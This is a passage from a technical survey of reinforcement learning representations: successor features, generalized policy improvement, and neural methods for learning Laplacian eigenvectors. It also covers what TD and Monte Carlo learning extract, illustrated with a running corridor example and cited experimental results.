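The agent learns ψ by temporal-difference learning, with the base features in place of the reward, and w by linear regression on the rewards it observes.

For a fixed policy and base features that depend only on the state, the matrix form is Ψ = MΦ, with one row per state. If the base features are one indicator per state, Φ is the identity matrix and the successor features are the successor representation. Suppose instead that the corridor has two base features, a constant 1 and an indicator of state 4. The successor features are 10 in every state for the constant and column 4 of M for the indicator. If every step costs 0.1 and state 4 still pays 1, then w = (−0.1, 1) and V = (0.53, 0.87, 1.63, 2.97). Computing V requires no new learning about the corridor.

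The two base features cannot express a reward in state 1. The best fit gives each of the first three states a reward of 1/3 whether the true reward is in state 1, 2 or 3, so an agent with these features predicts the same values for all three tasks. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls this dependence on the span of the base features the central limitation of the method. Barreto and colleagues observe that the linear assumption is not restrictive in principle, because the reward itself can be one of the base features. But this doesn't help an agent that has to choose its base features before it knows the reward.

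### Combining old policies for a new reward

Successor features give the value of an old policy under a new reward, but that policy may perform poorly on it. Barreto and colleagues add a rule for choosing actions, called generalized policy improvement. The agent stores the successor features ψ₁, …, ψₙ of several policies. Given the weights w of a new task, it computes Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w for every policy and every action, and takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies.

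The rule can produce a policy far better than any of the policies it combines. Suppose the agent knows two policies for the corridor, always left and always right, and the reward moves to state 2. Both policies pass through state 2 at most once, so neither is worth more than 1 from any state. In state 2, stepping right and then following the always-left policy is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, because the agent returns to the reward after two steps. Stepping left and then always going right is worth the same. Under the rule, the agent goes right in state 1 and left in state 3, so it visits state 2 on every other step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 from state 2. No policy does better, since no action lets the agent stay in state 2.

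Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state and for every action. If the stored action values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). To prove the result for exact values, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest of the stored values. At the next state, Q_max for the new policy's action is at least the value any stored policy would get there. So r + γQ_max(next state, new action) averages at least Qᵢ(s, a) for every stored policy i, and hence at least Q_max(s, a). Repeating this step never lowers the value, and in the limit it becomes the new policy's value.

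A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one. If the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights w₁, …, wₙ, the loss on a task with weights w is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance from w to the nearest stored task, multiplied by the length of the longest base feature vector, plus the error term above. The bound implies that similar tasks transfer well, but it is loose because the factor 2/(1 − γ) is large when γ is near 1. For example, it is 200 when γ = 0.99.

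The main experiment used a continuous map of four rooms with three classes of objects to pick up or avoid on the way to a goal. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, which created a sequence of 250 tasks. An agent with successor features and the new rule earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies directly. That method earned about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard way to learn the action values of the best policy. The results held over 30 runs, and also when the agent learned its base features from the first 20 tasks.

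In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the designers had already supplied the features needed for the 8 unseen tasks by using the negated distances to all 12 targets as base features.

### What stays fixed

A new reward in the span of the base features changes only w. A change in the dynamics changes ψ, and so does a new policy, as the two matrices for the corridor show. Barreto and colleagues present this separation as an advantage, because the agent needs to relearn only the part that has changed. But Carvalho and colleagues note that even a small change in the transitions has effects throughout the successor representation. In the corridor, a wall between states 2 and 3 changes all sixteen entries of M.

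Changes in policy are easier to handle than changes in dynamics. A single network can take the task weights w as an extra input and learn ψ(s, a, w) for a whole family of policies. *Proto Successor Measure* (2024) proves that the successor measure of every policy is one fixed function plus a weighted sum of other fixed functions, where only the weights depend on the policy. In the corridor, for a given starting state and action, there are eight visit counts, one for each pair of state and action. The visits to each state must equal the discounted flow into it, plus 1 if it is the start. These four equations hold for every policy, so four numbers are enough to determine all eight counts. But the equations contain the transition probabilities, so the functions stay fixed only as long as the dynamics do.

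### How joint learning makes features collapse

If the agent sees only images, it has to learn the base features too. The obvious approach is to train both networks on the temporal-difference error for successor features,

½ ‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖².

When the agent learns values, the reward in the error comes from the environment. Here the network also produces φ, which takes the reward's place, so it can make the error zero by giving the same output for every state. With γ = 0.9, it can output 0.1 for every base feature and 1 for every successor feature, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0. The features then contain no information about the state. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this solution, in which φ is any constant vector and ψ is that vector divided by 1 − γ. Scaling φ to length 1, a common precaution, doesn't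 rule this out, because a constant vector can have length 1.

This shows that collapse is possible. To test whether it happens in training, Chua and colleagues trained an agent this way in a small two-room environment. The successor features of different inputs all came to point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity approached 1), and the agent performed poorly.

Their remedy replaces this error with two others that use real rewards. The first trains w to predict the reward from φ and leaves φ unchanged (a "stop-gradient"). Most rewards in these tasks are zero, so a network that could adjust φ to predict them would tend towards φ = 0. Learning deteriorated without the stop-gradient in a 3D four-room environment. The second error trains φ and ψ together so that ψ · w satisfies the Bellman equation for action values, which constant features cannot do because rewards differ between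 states.

Chua and colleagues compared this agent with DQN, a standard deep network for action values, and with successor-feature agents that avoid collapse in other ways, such as reconstructing the input image, keeping the base features perpendicular to one another or using fixed random features. The agents faced two tasks in turn, and in the mazes they faced each task twice. Every comparison used five random seeds. The new agent matched or outperformed the alternatives in 2D and 3D mazes and in simulated robot control. In a version of the four rooms where actions sometimes had random results, the other successor-feature agents failed to learn the second task once the probability of a random result reached 0.3, but the new agent still learned it.

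Chua and colleagues also present a proof that minimising the two errors yields true successor features, but the two equations alone guarantee less. If r = φ · w and ψ · w = r + γψ′ · w, where ψ′ stands for the successor features at the next step, then substituting the first equation into the second gives (φ + γψ′ − ψ) · w = 0. This constrains the features only along the direction w. With a single task, the other directions are free, so whether they reflect the dynamics has to be measured. Chua and colleagues did this by comparing the learned features with the exact matrix M.

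The remedy also needs rewards, which an agent that learns its features beforehand doesn't have. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features without rewards by training the network to predict its own features at the next step, with a penalty that keeps the base features perpendicular. In its experiments, the combination worked well when the data covered little of the environment, whereas in Chua and colleagues' experiments such a penalty interfered with learning. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) avoids collapse by taking the base features as given, but names collapse as a risk for the next step of learning them jointly.

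### Successor features without learning them

A way round both problems follows from the eigenvector proof. Since Ψ = MΦ, a base feature φᵢ that is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λᵢ has the successor feature

ψᵢ = φᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ).

With this formula, ψ doesn't have to be learned, and the features can't collapse because no network can change them. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent built on the formula. The agent only has to fit the reward by linear regression on the eigenvectors, and multiplying each weight by 1/(1 − γλᵢ) gives the weights for V. The paper's title refers to a hypothesis in neuroscience that certain neurons involved in navigation encode these eigenvectors.

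More generally, successor features are fixed combinations of the base features whenever P maps every base feature to a combination of base features. This condition fails for the constant and the indicator of state 4, because P maps the indicator to (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), which is not a combination of the two.

The agent needs Q(s, a) to choose actions, and eigenvectors over states are not enough to represent it. If the agent in the corridor keeps only the constant eigenvector and the next one, (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65), stepping right turns the second into (−0.27, 0.27, 0.65, 0.65), which is not a linear combination of the two. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues therefore build the graph from state-action pairs.

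Their agent uses the eigenvectors of a uniform random walk, so its features don't change when its behaviour does. But it always acts greedily on the random walk's values, which amounts to a single step of policy improvement. This is enough to reach the goal when there is only one and moves have certain outcomes, because each greedy move either reaches the goal or leads to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as high, and values are bounded. The argument doesn't hold when there are penalties. In their example, a mouse must walk through a narrow corridor lined with lava to reach some cheese. A random walker would probably step into the lava, so the corridor has a negative value and the greedy mouse never enters it.

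The test was a 12-by-12 maze with 84 free cells and no lava. The goal alternated between two places over four phases of 250,000 steps each. One version of the agent received images and used a network trained beforehand to output the exact eigenvectors. Another received its cell number and built its graph as it explored. Over five seeds, both came close to the maximum return early in the first phase and stayed there, with brief dips when the goal moved. DQN and the agent from Chua and colleagues lost most of their return each time the goal moved.

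Côté-Gauthier and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison. The image-based version started with a complete description of the maze, and the other version always had access to its current cell, while the competing methods had to learn everything from images. The agents also kept 128 of the 336 possible eigenvectors, more than a third, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a small set would do. The walls never moved, so the experiment measured adaptation to new rewards only, and the successor features would have been out of date as soon as a wall changed.

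## How can a neural network learn Laplacian eigenvectors from samples?

For a million states, computing the Laplacian's eigenvectors directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. The small matrices that sufficed in the Blockers task work only when the state splits into parts. When the states are camera images, the agent can't write the Laplacian down, because it sees few of the possible images. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, instead train a network that takes a state as input and outputs that state's entries in the d smoothest eigenvectors.

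### A loss made of sampled transitions

Let f₁, …, f_d be the network's outputs, each a vector with one entry per state, and let L = I − P with P symmetric. The sum of the smoothness scores, Σ f_kᵀLf_k, over all sets of d perpendicular vectors of length 1 is smallest when the vectors span the same space as the d smoothest eigenvectors. The minimum is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues. This sum is the graph drawing objective, named after a method of laying out a graph so that connected nodes are close together.

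The agent can estimate this sum without knowing L, because each smoothness score adds up squared changes along transitions:

fᵀLf = ½ Σ P(u,v)(f(u) − f(v))², summed over all pairs of states u and v.

Apart from a constant factor, this is an average over transitions. Wu and colleagues therefore minimise

G = ½ E[Σ (f_k(u) − f_k(v))²],

where u is a state that the policy visits, v is the next state, and the sum runs over the d features. To match this scaling, each feature must have an average square of 1, in place of length 1. The corridor's second eigenvector is then (−1.31, −0.54, 0.54, 1.31). Moves between states 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 each make up a quarter of all steps, and the rest are bumps into a wall, which leave f unchanged. Half the average squared change is ½ × ¼ × (0.59 + 1.17 + 0.59) = 0.29, which is the eigenvalue.

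On its own, G rewards collapse, because it is zero when the network gives the same output for every state. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues add the penalty

β Σ (E[f_j(u)f_k(u)] − δ_jk)², summed over all pairs of features,

where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Squaring a single sample would overestimate the square of the average, so they draw two states u and v independently and multiply f_j(u)f_k(u) − δ_jk by f_j(v)f_k(v) − δ_jk. Summed over all pairs of features, the products come to (φ(u)·φ(v))² − ‖φ(u)‖² − ‖φ(v)‖² + d. Training therefore pulls the features of successive states together, while it pushes those of independently drawn states towards being perpendicular and keeps their lengths away from zero.

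Wu and colleagues tested the loss on a four-room grid of 152 states, giving the network the cell number, the coordinates or an image as input. The learned features came closer to the smallest possible G than those from two earlier methods that decompose matrices built from samples. The researchers computed G after replacing the learned features with a perpendicular basis of the same space, so the test shows that the network found roughly the right space, but not whether any single feature is an eigenvector.

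### Why the features come out rotated

The loss can be as low for mixtures of the eigenvectors as for the eigenvectors themselves. In the corridor, let e₁ be the constant eigenvector and e₂ the next one, both with length 1. The vectors (e₁ + e₂)/√2 ≈ (−0.11, 0.16, 0.54, 0.82) and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 ≈ (0.82, 0.54, 0.16, −0.11) are also perpendicular and of length 1. Each has a score of 0.146, and the two scores sum to 0.293, the same total as for e₁ and e₂. Any rotation of the d eigenvectors within their span also leaves the total unchanged.

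Rotation doesn't matter if the agent only predicts values linearly from all the features, because the rotated features span the same space. It does matter when the agent needs an eigenvalue for each feature, as in the formula φᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ) for successor features, or uses one eigenvector at a time as a reward for discovering options. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) shows that rotated features tend to have more peaks and troughs. Options that climb rotated features end sooner and explore less.

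*Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* distinguishes the eigenvectors from their rotations by minimising Σ c_k f_kᵀLf_k with decreasing weights, c₁ > c₂ > … > c_d > 0, usually d, d − 1, …, 1. With weights 2 and 1 in the corridor, the objective is 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.293 = 0.293 for the true eigenvectors, 0.439 for the rotated pair, and 0.586 for the eigenvectors in the wrong order. The paper proves that the ordered eigenvectors are the only minimum, up to sign, if the d smallest eigenvalues are all different and the learned vectors stay in the span of the d smoothest eigenvectors.

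It measures accuracy by the absolute cosine similarity between each feature and the corresponding true eigenvector, averaged over ten features and three runs. The two grids are discrete, and in the two "Point" environments the agent moves through continuous space:

| environment and input | equal weights | decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| GridRoom, coordinates | 0.239 | 0.991 |
| GridMaze, coordinates | 0.220 | 0.962 |
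| GridRoom, image | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze, image | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom, coordinates | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| PointMaze, coordinates | 0.255 | 0.779 |

A random rotation of ten eigenvectors would score about 0.26 on average, so the equal-weight results are consistent with a network that found the right space but an arbitrary rotation within it. The choice of decreasing weights mattered little, since two other sequences scored 0.952 and 0.960, against 0.968 for the default.

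### Recovering the eigenvalues too

The weighted loss still relies on a penalty to keep the features perpendicular and of the right length, which it does only approximately. Suppose a feature already points in the direction of an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ and has squared length s. Its share of the loss is proportional to μs + b(s − 1)², where b is the strength of the penalty. This is smallest at s = 1 − μ/(2b), so the feature is too short unless μ is zero. Increasing b reduces the error but makes the network harder to train. Gomez and colleagues found that the best b differed between environments. Earlier work had chosen b by comparing the results with the true eigenvectors, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have.

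They also argue that training on the weighted loss can still settle on rotated features, but they prove only that the features violate the constraints wherever training settles.

Their own loss, the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective, is

Σ f_kᵀLf_k + Σ β_jk(f_j · [f_k] − δ_jk) + b Σ (f_j · [f_k] − δ_jk)²,

where the last two sums include only pairs with k ≤ j. Training minimises it over the features and maximises it over the numbers β_jk. The square brackets stand for a stop-gradient, so f_j has to become perpendicular to the features before it, but those features don't move to accommodate it. The first feature thus trains as if it were alone, and the second as if the first were fixed. Each β_jk keeps changing as long as its constraint is violated, so training can't come to rest until the constraints hold exactly.

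At that point the penalty has no effect on the features, and the condition for f₁ is 2Lf₁ + β₁₁f₁ = 0, so f₁ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −β₁₁/2. The condition for f₂ is 2Lf₂ + β₂₁f₁ + β₂₂f₂ = 0. Taking the inner product with f₁ gives β₂₁ = 0, because f₁ · f₂ = 0 and f₁ · Lf₂ = Lf₁ · f₂, which is a multiple of f₁ · f₂ and therefore also 0. So f₂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −β₂₂/2, and the same argument applies to the remaining features. In the corridor, β₂₂ should settle at −0.59.

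This argument allows any eigenvectors in any order. Gomez and colleagues prove that only the order from smoothest to least smooth is stable, if the eigenvalues are all different and b is greater than 2. As a check, they shuffled the network's outputs every 20,000 training steps, and the features recovered each time.

Their main test compared this loss with the weighted one on 12 grids, with 11 eigenvectors, a million transitions and 60 random seeds. They set b for the weighted loss to the value that had worked best on three of the grids. With coordinates as input, the new loss reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 on 11 grids. The weighted loss reached 0.99 on only four, and scored 0.30 and 0.38 on the two smallest mazes. On the smallest, its eigenvalue estimates were zero for nine of the 11 features, so those features did not vary between successive states, which should be true only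 of the constant eigenvector.

On the remaining grid, a symmetric arrangement of four rooms, the new loss scored 0.84. Several of this grid's eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal, so the loss barely distinguishes their eigenvectors. That may not fully explain the score, because a single square room also has pairs of equal eigenvalues, and the loss scored 0.99 there.

The new loss did worse on images than on coordinates, reaching 0.99 on only six of 12 grids and falling to 0.62 on one large maze. In some runs the output collapsed to a constant, though Gomez and colleagues had kept the settings they used for coordinates. The eigenvalues were also less accurate than the eigenvectors. In a four-room grid, the first three non-zero eigenvalues came out as 0.039, 0.046 and 0.091 instead of 0.049, 0.058 and 0.112. The weighted loss gave even less accurate eigenvalues.

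In an experiment on one maze, removing the β terms from the loss didn't reduce the accuracy of the eigenvectors, so the terms' practical benefit there was providing the eigenvalues. Increasing b during training had a large effect. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for predicting values with imperfect eigenvectors.

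Each of these networks learns the eigenvectors of one graph and must be retrained for a new one. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (Haluška, Solinas et al., 2026) instead trains a single network on a family of graphs. Given a sample of a graph's edges, the network produces Laplacian features for that graph, even if it has never seen the graph before. The evaluation scored how often connected nodes were closer together in feature space than unconnected ones, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. On random trees the score was 0.99 with 10 nodes and 0.95 with 20. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, it fell from 0.98 to 0.85 over the same sizes. The graphs are tiny, but the method offers a way to update features without retraining when the transitions change.

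### Distance in feature space is not travel time

Wu and colleagues used the distance between two states' features to shape rewards, paying the agent more the closer it got to the goal. In mazes the agent learned faster this way than with a reward only at the goal or with one based on straight-line distance. But the distance between Laplacian features can put states in the wrong order, even in the corridor. The table gives squared distances from state 4, first for the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors and then for all three:

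| | to state 3 | to state 2 | to state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two eigenvectors | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| all three eigenvectors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| two eigenvectors, rescaled | 1.50 | 3.91 | 5.83 |
| all three eigenvectors, rescaled | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Adding eigenvectors makes the distance between states less informative. With two eigenvectors, state 1 appears closer to state 4 than state 2 does. With all of them, every pair of states is equally far apart, because the rows of a square matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 are also perpendicular and of length 1.

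Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The squared distance between s and s′ becomes

Σ (e_k(s) − e_k(s′))²/μ_k, leaving out the constant eigenvector.

When the sum includes all the other eigenvectors, it is proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from s to s′ and back. In the corridor, the commute times from state 4 are 8, 16 and 24, four times the values in the last row of the table. The factor 1/(1 − γλ), which scales each eigenvector's contribution to the value function, also approaches 1/μ as γ approaches 1. Rescaling requires the individual eigenvectors, because a rotated feature combines eigenvectors with different eigenvalues.

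An agent in a large environment can use only a few eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the commute time by a constant times the sum of 1/μ over the omitted ones. They argue that this is small because the omitted eigenvalues are the largest, but the sum has one term for every omitted eigenvector, so it can be large when there are many states. Their experiments are better evidence. In two grids and two continuous mazes, with 10 runs per goal, agents using rescaled distances needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the same performance as agents using plain Laplacian distances. Plain distances did no better with the true eigenvectors, so poor approximation wasn't the cause of their weakness.

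Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested learned Laplacian distances on data from a real water treatment plant in Alberta, in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*. Their model of the plant repeatedly finds the stored sensor readings most similar to the current ones and moves to the readings that came next. With a week of data and 142 inputs, it produced sequences of 30,000 steps. Laplacian distances matched the recorded membrane pressure more closely than distances between raw readings did. Raw distances worked better for choosing the learning rate of an agent that predicts temperature and turbidity, possibly because Coblin and colleagues had tuned the Laplacian features for pressure.

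### Planning with Laplacian distances

An agent that plans at decision time uses a learned model of its environment to compare possible action sequences before each move. Small errors in the model accumulate over long sequences, so distant goals are difficult. Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, present a planner called ALPS that divides the journey into short stretches. It prepares from a fixed dataset of past behaviour:

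1. It learns eigenvectors and eigenvalues with the loss of Gomez and colleagues, from pairs of states one or more steps apart, and rescales the features.
2. It trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. It trains a policy, called the behaviour prior, to imitate the actions that led from one state to a later one in the data.
4. It groups the states into clusters by their rescaled features, and connects two clusters if the data contain enough transitions between them.

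Given a goal, ALPS finds the shortest path through the clusters and moves towards the centre of the next one. It starts with an action sequence from the behaviour prior, generates random variations, and runs them through the model. It favours sequences that stay close to the target in the rescaled space, with a small penalty for large actions. ALPS refines the best sequences over several rounds, executes the first action of the best one, and plans again.

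The comparison with PcLast, an earlier planner of similar design that learns its feature space by a different method, best isolates the effect of the features. Shehmar and colleagues removed the behaviour prior from ALPS, which PcLast lacks, and tested both planners on reaching targets in three small mazes from images, with 10 seeds. With a single cluster, and therefore no intermediate targets, PcLast succeeded in 51%, 30% and 35% of attempts and ALPS in 94%, 92% and 91%. With 16 clusters, PcLast succeeded in 57% to 62% of attempts and ALPS in 94% to 97%.

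They then ran the full planner on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, against six methods that learn without a model of the environment. The table shows success rates in per cent on some of the tasks, averaged over eight seeds:

| robot and task | data | ALPS | best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ant, giant maze | short trips | 92 | 2 |
| humanoid, giant maze | short trips | 62 | 3 |
| ant, large maze | noisy exploration | 90 | 10 |
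| ant, giant maze | long trips | 69 | 65 |
| humanoid, medium maze | short trips | 68 | 88 |
| ball, maze with teleporters | short trips | 13 | 44 |
| arm, moving two cubes | scripted play | 2 | 40 |

ALPS had its largest advantage when the data contained no complete route to the goal and the planner had to join partial ones. With the ant in the large maze and training data from short trips, removing the path through clusters cut its success rate from 95% to 11%. Removing the behaviour prior cut it to zero, so the Laplacian features don't account for all of the method's success.

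The failures in the teleporter mazes come partly from the loss. Its term (f(u) − f(v))² doesn't depend on the order of the two states, so the features place a teleporter's entrance near its exits although the agent can't travel back through it. ALPS heads for the teleporter when the goal is near an exit, even though some exits lead to an area that the agent can never leave.

Shehmar and colleagues give a different reason for the failure on the two-cube task. The graph covers every combination of arm and cube positions, so two identical movements of one cube are far apart in feature space if the other cube is in a different place each time.

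## Which features does a network acquire when it is trained to predict successors?

The networks in the last section learned eigenvectors because researchers designed a loss for that purpose. In deep reinforcement learning, features are more often a by-product of training a network to predict many discounted sums at once. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* derives the resulting features, which depend on both the sums and the rule used to learn them.

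The cumulant matrix G has a row for each state and a column for each cumulant. The correct predictions are the entries of MG, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor representation. If G is the identity matrix, each cumulant is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, so the network has to predict all of M. Its predictions are ΦW, where Φ holds d features per state and W holds a column of weights per cumulant. With fewer features than states, ΦW usually can't equal MG, and the learning rule determines what the features leave out.

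To simplify the problem, the analysis assumes a fixed policy and tabular features, meaning that training can change one state's features without affecting any other state's. The clearest results also assume that every state counts equally and that G = I.

### Three learning rules

Under the Monte Carlo rule, the agent follows its policy, sums the discounted cumulants it observes, and fits ΦW to these sums, which is ordinary regression on MG. Whatever G is, the learned features span the top d left singular vectors of MG, because these give the best approximation with d features. Bellemare and colleagues prove more generally that a network that predicts a set of value functions acquires their principal components. They point out that these are essentially proto-value functions when the policy is uniformly random and G = I.

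Temporal-difference learning moves ΦW towards the target G + γPΦW, which it treats as a constant when computing the update. Suppose G = I and training has converged. Then (I − γP)ΦWWᵀ = Wᵀ because the features no longer change, and Wᵀ is Φ times an invertible matrix because the weights no longer change. Together these give MΦ = ΦC for some matrix C. The features therefore span an invariant subspace of M, and hence of P, so P maps every linear combination of the features to another such combination. This is the condition under which successor features are fixed linear combinations of the base features.

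Any d eigenvectors of P span an invariant subspace, but not all of these subspaces are stable under training. If P has a full set of real eigenvectors and the weights are always optimal for the current features, every choice except the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues is unstable, so a small disturbance drives the features away from it. This doesn't prove that training reaches the top d eigenvectors.

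The third rule, residual gradient, minimises the same error but also differentiates through the target. The loss is then the squared size of (I − γP)ΦW − G, which is minimised when (I − γP)Φ spans the top d left singular vectors of G. With G = I, all singular values of G are equal, so every set of d features achieves the same minimum and the loss does not favour smooth features over jagged ones.

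| learning rule | features for cumulant matrix G | features when G = I |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | top left singular vectors of MG | top left singular vectors of M |
| temporal-difference | an invariant subspace of MGGᵀ | top invariant subspace of P, if there is one |
| residual gradient | M times the top left singular vectors of G | any subspace |

The first two rules give the same features when P is symmetric and G = I. The eigenvectors that P and M share are then perpendicular, and their eigenvalues in M are positive and grow with λ. These eigenvectors are therefore also the singular vectors of M, and both rules rank them in the same order. In the corridor, both would keep the constant vector and (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65).

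Temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning can favour different features when P is not symmetric, as in a three-state chain from *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022). States 1 and 2 each lead to state 2 or state 3 with probability 1/2, and state 3 always leads to state 1. The eigenvalues of P are 1, 0 and −0.5. With two features, temporal-difference learning favours the span of the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), which don't depend on γ. For γ = 0.9, the Monte Carlo rule favours the span of (1, 1, 1) and about (−0.37, 1, −0.63), and this second vector is 21 degrees away from (0, 1, −1). Lowering γ moves it towards (−0.5, 1, −0.5).

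*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* tested the theory on 30 random environments of 50 states, with three features and exact transition matrices. Each rule recovered its predicted features, and the first two rules agreed on symmetric matrices. Which features are better depends on how the agent later learns its real value function. If it uses Monte Carlo regression, the singular vectors of M give the lowest average error over random rewards. If it uses temporal-difference learning, neither the singular vectors nor the top invariant subspace is optimal in general, but in a four-state room with one feature, the invariant subspace did better as P became less symmetric.

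### A cycle on which training never settles

The condition "if there is one" in the table matters even in a three-state environment. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1. P has the eigenvalue 1, with eigenvector (1, 1, 1), and a pair of complex eigenvalues. Multiplying by P rotates the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) by 120 degrees.

P rotates the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) by 120 degrees, so it maps no line in that plane to itself. Two features therefore cannot span an invariant subspace that contains (1, 1, 1), because that subspace would have to include a line in the plane that P maps to itself. The only two-dimensional invariant subspace is the plane, which leaves out the most important eigenvector, (1, 1, 1).

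Suppose the first feature is the constant vector, the second is any vector in the plane, and the weights are always optimal. The temporal-difference update then does not change the constant feature. It moves the second feature at a right angle to its current direction, always the same way round, so this feature circles the plane forever at constant length. In the simulation in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, the two features kept rotating in this way.

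The paper proves that, averaged over random rewards, all the rotating features are equally good for learning a value function by temporal-difference learning, because rotating the plane changes neither P nor the distribution of rewards. But for one particular reward, the error depends on when training stops. It is zero if the second feature is parallel to the part of V that varies between states. With γ = 0.9, it can also exceed the length of that part, which is worse than predicting the same value everywhere.

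The circling occurs only in chains that are not reversible, meaning that they look different when run backwards. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, prove that in a reversible chain, joint training of features and weights is gradient descent on a weighted value error, so this error can't increase. They also simulated 100 random chains that were very likely not reversible, and the error still tended to fall, though not steadily. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) traces the "spinning" of temporal-difference learning to asymmetric transitions, and finds that the spinning causes trouble when the network also suppresses some directions of the update.

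### How many cumulants, and which ones?

The identity matrix has one cumulant per state, which is impossible with a million states. A common shortcut is to invent a smaller number T of random cumulants. For the Monte Carlo rule, *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* bounds the expected distance between the features from T Gaussian random cumulants and the ideal ones, the top d left singular vectors of M. The distance is 0 if the subspaces coincide and at most 1. With p = T − d and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … for the singular values of M, the bound is

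√(d/(p − 1)) · σ_{d+1}/σ_d + (e√T/p) · √(σ²_{d+1} + σ²_{d+2} + …)/σ_d.

If the singular values drop sharply after the first d, both terms are small and a few extra cumulants suffice. How sharply they drop depends on the environment and the discount. In the corridor, the second singular value is 0.28 times the first when γ = 0.9 and 0.77 times the first when γ = 0.5. Without a sharp drop, keeping the error below ε requires on the order of 1/ε² more cumulants than features, or about 100 more for ε = 0.1.

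The type of random cumulant also matters, and its effect depends on the learning rule. In a four-room grid with five features and 30 seeds, random indicators (cumulants that are 1 in some states and 0 in others) were the worst for the Monte Carlo rule but did well for temporal-difference learning, where unscaled Gaussian cumulants were the worst. Perpendicular cumulants were the best for both rules once there were enough of them.

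An agent that can train on only a few cumulants does better if they are fitted to the environment. For the Monte Carlo rule, the best T cumulants span the same subspace as the top T right singular vectors of M. For temporal-difference learning, the cumulants that preserve the top invariant subspace are orthogonal vectors that span it. The agent would therefore need to know the features already in order to choose the cumulants for learning them.

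One solution is to adapt the cumulants during training. The paper's method first trains a separate network by contrastive prediction, in which the network learns to tell a state's actual future from unrelated states. It then clusters states by this network's features and derives a cumulant from each cluster. States that lead to similar futures tend to share a cluster, so the cumulants reflect the transitions even though the method never computes M.

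The researchers compared this method with three others on the four-room grid and on a mountain car that receives a reward only at the goal:

- Gaussian random cumulants, fixed in advance.
- The top right singular vectors of M for a random policy. For the mountain car, this required dividing the state space into about 2,000 cells and simulating transitions between them.
- Learned indicators, each active in about 15% of states, taken from proto-value networks.

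Each network first learned to predict 40 or 80 sums, without rewards, on a fixed dataset collected by a random policy. The dataset had 100,000 transitions for the grid and 200,000 for the car. The researchers then replaced these predictions with a single set of action values and trained the whole network with DQN on the real reward. Over 30 seeds, the pre-trained agents learned faster than DQN agents trained from scratch. The two best methods were the exact singular vectors and the clusters, which depend most on the transitions.

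This agrees with the theory but tests it only loosely. DQN from scratch started more slowly, as expected, because it had none of the extra data. The comparison among the four kinds of cumulants is more informative, but the features kept changing during the second stage, so the result reflects a good starting point for the network more than the quality of the features.

### Random cumulants when rewards are rare

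*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* reaches a similar theory by a different simplification. It keeps the weights fixed at random values and lets the number of predictions grow without limit. If every prediction is of the same zero reward, the features at training time t are e^(−t(I − γP)) times their starting values, so the component along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the rates are 0.10, 0.36, 1 and 1.64. By t = 10, the constant component has shrunk to 37% of its starting size and the next one to 3%, while the other two are close to zero.

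The features thus align with the smoothest eigenvectors even without a reward, but they also shrink towards zero. An agent that goes a long time without one risks this collapse. Predicting random cumulants prevents it, because the correct predictions are then no longer zero. The features settle at M times a matrix of random noise, so they vary most along the leading left singular vectors of M. In the corridor, their average squared sizes along the four singular vectors are in the ratio 100 : 7.6 : 1 : 0.37.

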